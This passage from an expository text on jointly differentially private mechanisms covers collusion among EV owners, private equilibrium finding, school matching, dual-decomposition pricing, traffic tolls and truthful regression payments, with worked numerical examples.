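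Repetition also makes lying more worthwhile. A gain of 0.019 is about 4% of an evening owner's average payoff at the cut-off. If the count is near the cut-off every evening, the same lie gains her almost 7 over a year, and she has to work it out only once.

### Lying in company

Now suppose that $k$ agents agree on their false reports, share the suggestions they receive and choose their actions together. As under standard privacy, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, now for events about the outsiders' outputs. The other parameter grows from δ to

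$$\delta_k = \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta.$$

*Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) derives the same growth for a related privacy definition in which agents' types are random. For ten agents at ε = 0.1, $\delta_k$ is about 16 times δ.

The equilibrium premise needs an adjustment as well, because a Nash equilibrium protects only against one agent changing her action. In a λ-large game, the other $k-1$ members can change a member's payoff by at most λ each. With these two changes, the proof shows that each member gains at most

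$$\eta + U(\beta + k\varepsilon + \delta_k) + (k-1)\lambda.$$

Coalition members cannot raise this limit by sharing their suggestions, since the ideal payoff $v_i$ is already defined for an agent who knows everyone's action. But the limit applies to each member, so the coalition's total gain can grow roughly with $k^2$.

The table shows what happens with unlocked chargers when some of the 501 evening owners jointly ask for night and then charge in the evening. One owner's charging time does not affect another's payoff, so the term with λ is zero.

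| Owners who lie | Gain for each | Limit for each | Gain for all the liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.7 | 1.38 |
| 30 | 0.208 | 2.1 | 6.24 |

For ten owners, the limit already equals the most an evening owner can ever get, so it rules out nothing. These coalitions also need no enforcement, because each member gains by lying whatever the others do.

Chen, Egerstedt and Wang list robustness to collusion as one advantage of joint privacy over VCG payments. Under VCG, two people who both exaggerate enough in favour of one site can get it and pay nothing, because either report alone would have been enough to select it. Under joint privacy, the damage at least grows gradually with the number of liars. One disadvantage, according to Chen, Egerstedt and Wang, is that without payments, agents may have less reason to take part and may simply act on their own preferences.

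Locking the chargers protects against owners who lie for their own benefit, but not against a group whose members can pay one another. At the cut-off, an evening owner who asks for night and has to charge at night loses 0.48, but her request saves every other evening owner 0.019 on average. If 26 of them share the cost of compensating her, they are all better off.

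## Computing recommendations that one report barely moves

In the charging network, the slot an owner asks for is her best response at either price, so the operator only has to add noise to a count. In most games, an agent's best response depends on what everyone else does, so the mediator has to compute an equilibrium from the reports while limiting how much any single report changes what it suggests to the other agents.

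Kearns and colleagues meet both requirements by simulating agents who adjust their behaviour each round. The agents react to one another only through noisy numbers, which limits how far one report's influence can spread. One version finds a correlated equilibrium in any large game, and the other finds a Nash equilibrium in congestion games.

### Learning from noisy losses

The general version relies on a *no-regret* learning rule. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent's *loss* from an action is 1 minus her expected payoff. Her *regret* is how much lower her average loss would have been under some fixed rule for replacing her actions, such as "whenever I went to the beach, go to the mountains instead". No-regret rules shift probability towards actions with low past losses and drive regret towards zero however the losses arise. If every agent's regret is small, the average of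 the simulated play is an approximate correlated equilibrium, because no such replacement helps in a correlated equilibrium.

The mediator collects the reports and runs the whole simulation itself:

1. It starts every agent on a mixed strategy (a set of probabilities for her actions) that makes all $k$ actions equally likely.
2. In each round, it works out every agent's loss from every action, given the others' current mixed strategies.
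3. It adds fresh Laplace noise to each of these losses.
4. It applies the no-regret rule to the noisy losses, which gives each agent's mixed strategy for the next round.
5. After $T$ rounds, it gives each agent only her own sequence of mixed strategies.

To turn the sequences into suggestions, the mediator picks one round at random, the same for everyone, and draws each agent's action from her strategy for that round.

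In the day-out game, 1,001 people choose between the beach and the mountains. In the first round, half the crowd is expected at each place. A beach type's loss is 0.5 at the beach and 0.75 in the mountains, so apart from the noise, the rule moves her towards the beach and moves mountain types towards the mountains. If the two types are about equally common, it is an equilibrium for each type to go to its favourite place, since a beach type is better off at the beach as long as more than a third of the people go there. One false report shifts the crowd by about one person in a thousand, whereas it could move all 1,001 under the mediator that sent everyone to the minority's favourite place.

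### Why influence does not snowball

Suppose person 17 changes her report. In round 1 everybody plays all actions with equal probability, whatever their types, so nobody else's losses change. In round 2 her strategy may be completely different. Because the game is λ-large, this changes anyone else's loss by at most λ, which is 0.001 in the day-out game. The noise is added to hide a change of that size.

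By round 3, person 17's report can also change the others' strategies, which affect everyone's losses. But it can change those strategies only through the noisy losses from round 2. Once the values of those noisy losses are fixed, everyone else's strategy in round 3 is the same whatever she reported. Only her own strategy differs, so the others' losses again change by at most λ. The same argument covers every later round.

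The total privacy cost is therefore at most the cost of releasing $nkT$ noisy numbers, each with sensitivity λ. Adding up their values of ε would be very expensive, since 100 rounds of the day-out game produce about 200,000 numbers. A sharper composition theorem, by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, makes the total grow only with the square root of that number, in exchange for a small δ. Kearns and colleagues accordingly use noise of scale

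$$b = \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{8nkT\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The privacy is joint rather than standard because person 17's own losses, and so her own sequence, can depend on her type without limit.

With the same noise, running more rounds improves accuracy but weakens privacy. Without noise, regret after $T$ rounds with $k$ actions is at most $k\sqrt{2\ln k/T}$. With two actions, that is 0.24 after 100 rounds and 0.024 after 10,000. But if the noise stays the same, ε is ten times as large for the longer run, so the mediator must add ten times as much noise to keep ε the same. The larger noise does little harm to the average, because it also averages out over more rounds. However, $T$ is limited because the learning rule accepts only losses between 0 and 1, so the noise must be small enough to keep each loss in that range.

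A correlated equilibrium supports only a strong mediator. Kearns and colleagues note that a private method for finding Nash equilibria in all large games would probably be too slow to be practical, because finding these equilibria is believed to be intractable even without privacy.

### Traffic and noisy counters

In 2013, Rogers and Roth introduced a simpler way to reach a Nash equilibrium in congestion games. A driver's delay depends only on how many cars use each road, so she can find her best route from those counts. The mediator simulates drivers taking turns. On her turn, a driver compares routes using a noisy count of the cars on each road. She switches to the best route if it appears to save her at least α, and otherwise keeps her current route.

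This process must end. The game's *potential* is the sum, over all roads, of the delay with one car on the road, with two cars, and so on up to the current number. When a driver switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as her own delay does. With $m$ roads and delays between 0 and 1 on each, the potential is between 0 and $mn$. If noise distorts the apparent delay of any route by at most Δ, and α is more than 4Δ, then every switch lowers the driver's actual delay, and therefore the potential, by at least α/2, so there are at most $2mn/\alpha$ switches.

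Privacy needs a limit on how many of those switches one driver can make, since each of hers changes the counts that everyone else uses. This is where largeness comes in. Just after a switch, a driver's route is within 2Δ of the best one available to her. Each switch by somebody else changes what she could save by at most λ, so many others must move before she has reason to move again. The result is a limit of

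$$\frac{4mn\lambda}{\alpha^2}$$

switches per driver. With ten roads, α = 0.5 and one car adding $1/n$ to the delay on a road, drivers switch at most 40 times on average, and no driver switches more than 1,600 times. Neither number depends on how many drivers there are.

The mediator needs the counts after every turn, and adding fresh noise to each count would weaken privacy too much. Kearns and colleagues use a counter by Chan, Shi and Song that groups turns into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise to the net change in each block. The count after seven turns is the sum of three noisy numbers, for turns 1 to 4, turns 5 and 6, and turn 7. Over a million turns, one switch affects only about 20 blocks, and each count combines at most about 20 noisy numbers.

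The record of noisy block totals serves as a billboard. With that record and her own type, a driver could retrace all her simulated switches and find her final route, so the billboard lemma gives joint privacy. If any driver exceeds the limit on switches, the mediator stops without suggesting anything. Stopping could reveal something about her report, so δ includes the small probability that it happens.

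When the simulation ends, no driver can save more than α + 2Δ by changing route, so the suggestions form an approximate Nash equilibrium, as a weak mediator requires.

### How fast the error shrinks

The bound on the gain from deviating has two main terms, the equilibrium error and the privacy term. For a general game with λ of about $1/n$, the equilibrium error is of order $k/(\varepsilon\sqrt{n})$ and the privacy term is of order ε. Lowering ε shrinks the privacy term but increases the equilibrium error, and the best balance is at ε of about $\sqrt{k}/n^{1/4}$. The total is then of the same order, up to logarithms. In congestion games the equilibrium error depends differently on ε, but balancing the terms again gives a total of order $n^{-1/4}$, now multiplied by $m^{3/4}$.

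The factor $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 for 10,000 agents and about 0.03 for a million, so it takes 100 times as many agents to cut the error to about a third. The error also includes the factor $m^{3/4}$, which is about 19 for 50 roads. This raises the figure for a million drivers to about 0.6, on a scale where one completely jammed road counts as 1.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are large. In the day-out game with 1,001 people, 100 rounds, ε = 0.1 and δ equal to one in a million, the formula for $b$ gives noise of scale 47 on losses between 0 and 1. The game would need more than 100 billion people to keep the noise within the range required by the proof of Kearns and colleagues, with a 1% chance of failure. A practical version could probably work with far fewer. The theorem shows how the error shrinks as a game grows, but it does not give a useful guarantee for a city. In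 2013, Kearns and colleagues also gave a much slower algorithm whose error depends less on the number of actions.

### A database hidden in a game

Kearns and colleagues also prove a limit on how accurate any private method can be. If a mediator were both private and very accurate, it could answer survey questions more precisely than privacy allows.

Suppose each of $n$ car owners has a secret bit, 1 for evening types and 0 for night types. An owner's payoff is 1 if she plays her own bit and 0 if she plays the other, so almost every owner plays her own bit in an approximate equilibrium. The game also has observers, who have no secrets. Each observer watches a group of owners, such as those in odd-numbered houses, and picks a number. Her payoff is higher the closer this number is to the fraction of all owners who are in the group and play 1. The number she picks in equilibrium is therefore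 an almost exact answer to a question about the secret bits.

The observers' suggestions are part of the output to "everyone else" from any owner's point of view. Joint privacy for the mediator thus makes the answers private in the standard sense. But Dinur and Nissim, and later Dwork and Yekhanin, had shown that sufficiently accurate answers to many such questions let an attacker reconstruct most of the database. The answers must therefore contain errors of a certain size, and so must the equilibrium. For constant ε and small δ, the equilibrium error must be at least of order

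$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}.$$

Without constants, this is about 0.003 for 10,000 agents and 0.0003 for a million.

The full proof uses only two actions per agent. It replaces each observer with a team of about $\log n$ observers, each supplying roughly one binary digit of the answer. A digit can flip when a single owner changes her action, which would give that owner too much influence for the game to count as large. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by making each observer's payoffs change gradually with the true answer, so that she is almost indifferent near the point where her digit flips.

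At a fixed ε, the noisy no-regret algorithm has an equilibrium error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ up to logarithmic factors, so it is close to optimal for general games. The slower rate of $n^{-1/4}$ arises because ε must also shrink for the incentive to lie to vanish. The lower bound doesn't show that this slower rate is optimal.

*Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) gives a newer impossibility result for players who compute an equilibrium by exchanging messages, without a mediator. Each player in a network plays a two-person game with every neighbour and must use the same strategy in all of them. If an eavesdropper can read every message, accuracy and privacy cannot both become perfect, however many players there are. Keeping the average gain from deviating below 1/112 requires a privacy parameter, closely related to ε, of at least 0.55.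 This is consistent with the results for mediators, because joint privacy exempts the output of the player whose payoffs are secret, while the eavesdropper here reads that player's messages too.

If the eavesdropper can read only a few channels, Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose error and average privacy parameter both vanish as the network grows. For sparse networks the rate is very slow, of order $1/(\ln n)^{1/3}$, which is still about 0.42 for a million players. The algorithm guarantees only that players gain little by deviating, because Liu and colleagues prove that no private algorithm can bring the strategies themselves close to an equilibrium. In a matching game, a small shift in one player's probabilities, from 51–49 to 49–51, can reverse a neighbour's best response, and such reversals can spread through the network. *Differentially Private Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking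 over Time-Varying Digraphs* (2025) reports convergence to an exact equilibrium with finite total privacy loss in aggregative games, illustrated with simulations of 6 to 17 players. Both papers aim to keep payoffs secret from observers, and neither shows that honesty is in the players' interest.

### Games that depend on a few totals

In an aggregative game with $d$ totals, such as the difference between the numbers of buyers and sellers of each stock, the mediator of Cummings and colleagues starts by trying guesses of the totals from a grid. For each guess, it finds every agent's near-best responses and checks whether some mix of them would produce the guessed totals. If so, the guess indicates an approximate equilibrium.

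This search also lets the designer choose among equilibria. The mediators of Kearns and colleagues may find a poor equilibrium, whereas the method of Cummings and colleagues can select one that nearly minimises any quantity summed over agents, such as total emissions.

With 100 possible values for each of ten totals, the grid has $10^{20}$ points. The mediator can test them all privately with noise that grows only in proportion to $d$, because it needs to report only one successful guess, and a technique known as *sparse vector* uses almost none of the privacy budget on failed tests. The mediator then has to find a strategy for each agent. It uses the exponential mechanism to pick a total that the current strategies miss badly, and every simulated agent adjusts her own mix of near-best responses to correct it. After enough repetitions, the totals are nearly right.

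| Type of game | Mediator | Error, without constants and logarithms | Factor in $n$ at 10,000 agents | At a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any large game, $k$ actions | Strong | $\sqrt{k}/n^{1/4}$ | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Congestion game, $m$ facilities | Weak | $m^{3/4}/n^{1/4}$ | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Aggregative game, $d$ totals | Weak | $\sqrt{d}/n^{1/3}$ | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The last error depends on the number of actions only through logarithms, so agents can have a vast number of options. In a market with $d$ contracts, for instance, a trader who can buy, sell or ignore each one has $3^d$ possible portfolios. But computing time grows exponentially with $d$, so the method is practical only when a few totals are enough to describe the game.

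The market's designer can also choose how much one trader affects prices. Cummings and colleagues let each contract's price rise linearly from 0 to 1 as the surplus of buyers over sellers goes from $-w/2$ to $w/2$. One trader can then move a price by $1/w$, and the market maker loses at most $w/16$ per contract. With a million traders and $w$ = 10,000, the loss is at most 625 per contract and the error is of order $0.2\sqrt{d}$. Raising $w$ to 100,000 cuts the error to about $0.05\sqrt{d}$ but raises the maximum loss to 6,250 per contract.

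### Matching students to schools

A similar method works when both sides have preferences. A matching of students to schools is *stable* if no student and school would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Stable matchings range from the best for students to the best for schools. Students cannot gain by lying under the standard procedure for finding the student-best matching, but they can sometimes gain by lying when the school-best matching is used.

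Suppose 1,000 students apply to two schools, H and Y, with 500 seats each. Students 1 to 500 prefer H and the rest prefer Y. School Y ranks the students from 1 to 1,000, while H ranks students 501 to 1,000 first and then 1 to 500. In the stable matching that is best for schools, each school gets its top 500 students and every student gets her second choice. If student 1 falsely claims that she would rather have no place than go to Y, then Y offers her seat to student 501, who prefers Y and leaves H. H then offers the free seat to student 1, so her lie gets her into her first choice.

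In *Approximately Stable, School Optimal, and Student-Truthful Many-to-One Matchings (via Differential Privacy)*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2014) limit such gains with private admission thresholds. Each school starts with the highest possible threshold score and lowers it while it has room. Students tentatively take their favourite among the schools whose thresholds they meet, and switch when they qualify for one they prefer. Noisy counters track enrolment, and each school holds back some seats in case its counter undercounts.

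The final thresholds form a billboard, and each student gets the school she ranks highest among those whose thresholds she meets. If the thresholds stay the same, lying can't get her a better school. A lie can help her only by changing the thresholds, so she gains at most ε + δ from it if her payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This bound holds whatever the other students report, so honesty is approximately dominant. The bound would hold even if the thresholds led to an unstable matching.

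Stability requires large schools. A student only moves up her list, so she affects each school's counter at most twice, when she arrives and when she leaves. The noise needed to hide her effect on all $m$ counters grows with $\sqrt{m}$. To keep the share of seats left empty because of this noise below α, each school needs a capacity of order $\sqrt{m}/(\varepsilon\alpha)$, up to logarithms. For 100 schools with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, this is 1,000 seats, or 200 if students list at most four schools. The omitted factors are huge, as with the mediators. For 100,000 students and scores out of 1,000, the paper's formula, which includes these factors, would have each school hold back more than a billion seats.

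Some empty seats are unavoidable. If student 1 withdraws from the example, Y again offers her seat to student 501, but H now has to offer its free seat to student 2. She leaves Y, which offers her seat to student 502, and the chain continues until all 999 remaining students have swapped schools. One report can therefore change every assignment in the exactly stable matching that is best for schools, so no private mechanism can always produce that matching, but leaving a few seats empty stops the chain.

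Kannan and colleagues make no assumptions about preferences, and their guarantee covers every student. Earlier results for large matching markets typically assumed random preferences and left a small share of participants with a reason to lie. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) criticises large-market guarantees in general for assuming that everyone is content with a nearly optimal report. It instead requires that, with high probability, honesty is exactly dominant for all agents at once.

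## Prices and payments that keep the joint guarantee

In the school example, admission thresholds coordinated students without revealing where anyone else was going. Prices can do the same for goods in short supply, because an agent who knows the prices can find her best response without knowing anything else about the other agents. A mechanism can therefore compute prices privately and give each agent her favourite allotment at those prices.

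### Prices from noisy demand

*Jointly Private Convex Programming* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2014) turned this idea into a general method called PrivDude, short for private dual decomposition. It covers problems in which agents affect one another only through $k$ shared limits, such as the power available in each hour. Agent $i$ values an allotment $x_i$ at $v_i(x_i)$, and the allotment uses an amount $c_{ij}(x_i)$ of resource $j$, whose supply is $b_j$. The aim is to maximise total value without exceeding the supply of any resource. Values must be concave and resource use convex, which rules out increasing returns.

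If there were no shared limits, each agent could simply take what she liked best. PrivDude puts a price $\lambda_j$ on each shared resource, so that agent $i$ can again choose alone by maximising

$$v_i(x_i) - \sum_j \lambda_j c_{ij}(x_i).$$

The mechanism collects the reports once and simulates a market:

1. It sets all prices to zero.
2. It finds each agent's favourite allotment at the current prices, according to her report.
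3. For each resource, it adds up the demand, subtracts the supply and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.
4. It raises the price in proportion to this noisy excess demand, or lowers it if there is a surplus, and keeps it between zero and a fixed maximum.
5. After many rounds, it announces the average prices and gives each agent the average of her own simulated choices.

Suppose 1,000 car owners share 300 evening chargers, and their values for an evening slot run evenly from 0.001 to 1. At a price of 0.6, 400 owners want a slot, so the price rises. It settles near 0.7, where 300 owners want a slot. An owner who values the slot at exactly 0.7 may want it in only half the rounds, and her average is then half a slot, or a slot every other evening.

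One false report changes the demand for evening slots by at most 1 in each round. It can affect the other owners' later choices only through the noisy prices, so its influence cannot build up over the rounds, just as it cannot with the mediators that simulate learning. The sequence of prices satisfies standard differential privacy, so by the billboard lemma the allotments satisfy joint differential privacy. An owner's bill depends only on the prices and her own allotment, so it needs no separate noise, unlike the bills in Huang and Kannan's mechanism.

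### When the truth is nearly best

Averaging can leave a few agents with allotments that are poor choices at the final prices. Hsu and colleagues therefore add a step for agents who have preferences over their own allotments. Anyone who could gain more than α by switching, at the final prices, gets her favourite allotment instead. If $u$ is an agent's value minus her bill, then whatever the others report,

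$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}[u] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{truth}}[u] + (2e^{\varepsilon}-1)\alpha + \delta B,$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on her payoff.

As with the school thresholds, privacy limits what a lie can gain by changing the prices. A lie that doesn't change the prices can gain at most α, because an honest agent's allotment is within α of her favourite. Truthful reporting is therefore approximately dominant. The mediators' guarantee holds only if the other agents follow their suggestions, but this mechanism's guarantee doesn't depend on this because it hands out the allotments itself.

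Suppose an owner values an evening slot at 0.9 and expects to pay 0.7. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, she can gain at most about 0.033 by lying. If she reports a value of only 0.1, she doesn't get the slot and forgoes a gain of 0.2. She would probably lose nothing by reporting 0.85, so small lies are again harder to discourage than large ones.

Agents can lie about their values and their personal limits, such as when they are at home, but not about how much of a resource an allotment uses. If they could lie about that, an owner could claim that her car draws half as much power as it does and pay half the price. Hsu and colleagues note that such lies are harmless if the mechanism can verify actual use and charge for it, as a metered charger would.

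### What the prices cost in accuracy

PrivDude satisfies personal limits exactly but can exceed the shared ones. Summed over all $k$ resources, the excess is of order

$$\frac{k\sigma}{\varepsilon},$$

up to logarithms, where σ measures how much one agent can change the demands. The loss of total value is of the same order, multiplied by the most that an extra unit of any resource can add. Apart from the logarithms, neither depends on the number of agents. When users send traffic through a network on paths of up to nine links, for example, the average excess per link is about 30 units at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, whether there are a thousand users or a million.

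The constants are again large. For the evening chargers, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and a 1% chance of failure, the proof allows a loss of about 465,000 with a million owners, which is more than the best possible total of 255,000. With 100 million owners and 30 million chargers, it allows a loss of 2.6% of the best total and 2.2% more slots than chargers.

Ensuring truthfulness increases the possible loss. The number of agents who need a new allotment is at most of order $k\sigma/(\varepsilon\alpha)$, again multiplied by the value of an extra unit. With 100 million owners and α = 0.1, the bound allows 3.3 million such owners, which could overfill the chargers by another 11%. At α = 0.01, the bound is ten times as large and exceeds the number of chargers.

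When the problem is linear and agents only use up resources, the mechanism can avoid exceeding the supply by holding some of it back at the start. It can also give out whole slots instead of fractions by picking one of an owner's simulated choices at random. An earlier algorithm, from *Private Matchings and Allocations*, also stayed within supply, but it gave up truthfulness for better accuracy. Unlike PrivDude, it also required that a higher price for one good never reduce demand for another, which rules out goods people want together, such as a charger and the parking space next to it.

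In a related problem under standard privacy, the private data determine one entire constraint, so no private solver can satisfy every constraint even approximately. The algorithms in *Solving Positive Linear Programs with Differential Privacy* (Ene, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore violate a limited number of constraints.

### Packing with less slack

Huang and Zhu improved on PrivDude for packing problems, in which agents want bundles of $m$ scarce resources. PrivDude changes each price by an amount proportional to excess demand. Their algorithm multiplies each price by a factor that depends on excess demand, then rescales all the prices to keep their sum fixed. To keep the average loss per agent below α, it needs a supply of each resource of order $\sqrt{m}/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, close to the lower bound given earlier. PrivDude needs $m/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, which is ten times as much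 with 100 resources, ignoring logarithms. With high probability, the allocation from Huang and Zhu's algorithm also stays within every supply limit.

They prove the lower bound much as Kearns and colleagues do for equilibria, by using a jointly private packing algorithm to answer counting questions about a database.

Both methods are slow, with a running time that grows as the cube of the number of agents. Huang and Zhu also give a version that handles each agent once, in random order. Each agent gets her favourite bundle at the current prices, and the prices for later agents are then adjusted using a noisy version of her demand. Her report cannot affect the price she pays, so truthful reporting is exactly optimal. This would hold even without the noise, which only protects her data from later agents.

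This version needs a larger supply of each resource, of order $\sqrt{nm}/(\alpha\varepsilon)$. With 100 resources, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, a million agents require a million units of each resource, which is enough for everyone, and 100 million agents require ten million. Yang and colleagues take a similar approach for users who share a budget. Each user's allocation depends on her own request, a noisy price and a noisy estimate of the remaining budget.

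### Tolls that steer traffic

The mediators for traffic games find an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be a poor way to use the roads. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a ring road, which always takes an hour, or a short road, which takes $y/1{,}000$ hours when $y$ cars use it. If everyone takes the short road, each trip takes an hour and nobody gains by switching. If half the drivers took the ring road, the average trip would take 45 minutes.

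A *marginal-cost toll* charges each driver for the delay she causes the others. If $\ell(y)$ is the delay on a road with $y$ cars, the toll is

$$(y-1)\,\big(\ell(y)-\ell(y-1)\big).$$

With 500 cars on the short road, the toll is 499 × 0.001, or the value of 0.499 hours. The 0.5-hour drive and the toll together come to 0.999 hours, against 1 hour on the ring road. If a driver moved from the ring road to the short road, the drive there would take 0.501 hours and the toll would rise to 0.5, for a total of 1.001, so nobody gains by switching.

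This works in general because these tolls make the potential of the game equal to the total delay. Each road's potential is the sum of the delay plus toll for one car, two cars and so on up to $y$, and the terms cancel to leave $y\,\ell(y)$. The routes that minimise total delay therefore minimise the potential, so no driver can lower her own cost by switching to another route.

The right tolls depend on where people are going, so the operator has to ask them. A driver might then lie to lower the toll on her route or to send others elsewhere. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators*, prevent this with a weak mediator called FlowToll. It first computes nearly optimal routes under joint privacy, which PrivDude cannot do because total delay is not a sum of separate terms for each driver. FlowToll then adds Laplace noise to the number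 of cars on each road and sets fixed tolls from the noisy counts. Finally, it gives a better route to the few drivers whose suggested routes are poor at those tolls.

Everyone faces the same tolls, so the tolls must satisfy standard privacy, while the routes need only joint privacy. In the two-road example with ε = 0.1 for the counts, the noise has a scale of 20 cars, which would typically change the toll by about 0.02 hours. One driver's report directly changes the true count by at most 1, and privacy also limits how much the report affects other drivers' routes.

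With the tolls in place, the routes form an approximate equilibrium, so the theorem on mediators applies, counting each driver's toll along with her delay. Rogers and colleagues measure delays on a scale where the delay on one road can be as high as $n$, the number of drivers. With $m$ roads, a driver can gain at most about $m^{3/2}n^{4/5}$ by lying or ignoring her route, and the average delay is within about $mn^{4/5}$ of the best possible. Relative to $n$, both bounds shrink slowly as the number of drivers grows. For a million drivers and ten roads, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first bound is twice the maximum possible delay on a single road, and the second is 63% of it.

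### Paying people for honest data

With prices, an agent's allotment gives her a reason to be honest. Someone who answers a survey receives no allotment, so the analyst has to provide that reason with a payment. In the regression problem of Cummings and colleagues, each person has features $x_i$ that the analyst can check, such as age and weight, and an answer $y_i$ that nobody can check, such as how much she drinks. On average, the answer is a weighted sum of the features, $\theta^\top x_i$, and the analyst wants to estimate the weights $\theta$.

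The analyst cannot compare an answer with the truth but can compare it with what other people's answers predict. This is called *peer prediction*. Let $p$ be the prediction of her answer from her features and the other people's data. Let $q$ be the prediction that the analyst would make from her own features and answer, starting from what was known about θ before the survey. The payment is

$$a - b\,(p - 2pq + q^2),$$

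where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. If she expects $p$ to be $\bar p$ on average, her expected payment is highest when $q = \bar p$, and any other $q$ costs her $b(q-\bar p)^2$.

She also learns something about θ from her true answer, and so about what prediction the others' data will give. If she and the analyst start from the same beliefs, the others are honest, and their estimate is right on average, $\bar p$ equals the $q$ that follows from her true answer. If the truth leads to a $q$ of 0.6 and a lie to 0.4, the lie costs her 0.04$b$.

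To add privacy, the analyst splits the participants at random into two groups and estimates θ three times, once from everyone and once from each group. Cummings and colleagues use *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights and so limits each person's influence, because one person's data can move an ordinary least squares estimate without limit. The analyst adds noise to all three estimates, publishes the one from everyone, and computes each person's $p$ from the estimate for the group that person is not in.

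A payment therefore depends only on the recipient's own data and a noisy estimate, as the billboard lemma requires. Each person's data enter two of the three estimates, so the mechanism is jointly private with parameter 2ε. The privacy guarantee holds even if the statistical assumptions are wrong, but accuracy and truthfulness may not. The ridge penalty biases the estimates, so the best report differs slightly from the truth, but the bias disappears as the number of people grows.

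### Who tells the truth

In this model, losing privacy harms person $i$ by at most $c_i\varepsilon^2$, where $c_i$ differs between people. In the equilibrium Cummings and colleagues describe, everyone whose $c_i$ is below a threshold reports truthfully, and the rest may report anything. The noisy estimates remain accurate because very few people are above the threshold.

Suppose at most one person in $\tau^2$ has a $c_i$ above τ. One permitted setting then has ε of about $n^{-3/4}$. For a million people, ignoring constants, ε is 0.00003, the threshold is 32 and the squared error of the estimate is 0.03. The total budget is also 0.03, or about 0.00000003 per person. The total falls as the population grows because ε shrinks, which leaves less privacy harm to compensate. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that the total would not approach zero if dealing with each person had a fixed cost.

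The incentives are just as small, since $b$ is one billionth in this setting and even a large lie costs a person only about that much. The bound on what she could gain by lying, including any privacy harm she avoids, is about 30 times larger. Truthful reporting is an approximate equilibrium, but people near the threshold might still do better by lying. Raising $b$ to one millionth would make a large lie cost a person more than she could gain from it, and the total budget would still be of order 1.

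Someone with a stake in the published estimate needs a larger payment. If the stake is worth up to 1 to her, privacy limits her gain from influencing the estimate to about 0.000016, but that is still thousands of times the payment she would lose by misreporting when $b$ is one billionth.

### Yes-or-no answers and many features

Qiu, Liu and Wang (2022), in *Truthful Generalized Linear Models*, extend the approach to yes-or-no answers and counts. The usual estimators for such data have no explicit formula and need many rounds of calculation, but the analyst collects data in a single round. They therefore transform the answers so that a least-squares formula approximates the usual estimate. They also allow occasional extreme answers, which they cut off at a limit. Features can occasionally be extreme too, so the privacy guarantee holds except on a small proportion of datasets, which are unlikely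 to occur.

For linear regression with a million people, one of their settings has ε of about 0.016, a squared error of 0.016 and a total budget of 0.06, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Only about four people in a million may be untruthful. This assumes that the share of people with a high $c_i$ falls exponentially, whereas Cummings and colleagues allow a slower decline.

Zhu, Manseur and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression*, consider data with far more features than people, such as genetic markers, of which only a few matter. They add noise to two summaries of the data, one of how the features vary together and one of how each varies with the answer, because with so many features, noise added to the final estimate would swamp it. They then set small entries in the first summary to zero and compute the estimate from the two summaries. The error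 bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from a thousand features to a million roughly doubles it. The method assumes that most pairs of features are nearly unrelated, unless there are at least about as many people as features. It satisfies joint privacy for all datasets, with a small δ.

All three papers report budgets that vanish as $n$ grows, but they make different assumptions about privacy harm. Compensating $n$ people costs about $n$ times the harm to each, so the budget vanishes only if that harm shrinks faster than $1/n$.

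| Paper | Assumed harm, at most about | ε must be below about | With a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues | $c_i\varepsilon^2$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.001 |
| Qiu and colleagues | $c_i\varepsilon^4$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.03 |
| Zhu and colleagues | $c_i\varepsilon^3$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.01 |

The later papers need these weaker harms because their estimators need a larger ε. Zhu and colleagues' error bound vanishes only if ε stays well above $n^{-1/2}$, which is 0.001 for a million people. If the harm were $c_i\varepsilon^2$, no ε would make both the error and the budget vanish under their bounds. At ε = 0.01, their assumption makes the harm a hundred times smaller than $c_i\varepsilon^2$.

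*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies people who want the model's predictions to be close to their own true values and who don't care about privacy. The paper's mechanism uses no noise or payments, and no group can gain by lying. But with $d$ parameters, its squared error can be up to $d+1$ times the least possible, and the paper proves that no mechanism of this kind can guarantee a smaller factor.

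### Why a payment must stay private

A payment that rewards honesty has to depend on the report, so it reveals something about the report. Someone who knows a person's features, the formula and a good estimate of θ can use her payment to work out how far $q$ is from $p$. That leaves at most two possible values of $q$, and often only one plausible answer.

If the analyst published the payments, each would have to satisfy standard privacy. For payments between 0 and 1 dollar and ε = 0.1, the expected payments for a true and a false answer could differ by at most five cents. To make a true answer earn 20 cents more on average than a false one, the analyst would need a maximum payment of at least four dollars. If the payments are kept private, the difference can be as large as the analyst likes at any ε.

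Each owner's bill must also be sent through a private channel. The price of an evening slot is public, so anyone who sees that an owner paid it knows that she charged in the evening.

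## Distributed optimisation through a central server

PrivDude collects every agent's report once and then simulates the whole market. In other systems, the agents do part of the calculation themselves. Each agent keeps its objective to itself and sends a server only its current *state*, such as its position or the power it is drawing. The server combines the states and sends back a signal, which each agent uses to adjust its state. This exchange repeats, sometimes for many thousands of rounds, so an agent can lie in every round instead of once.

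### Scheduling a night's charging

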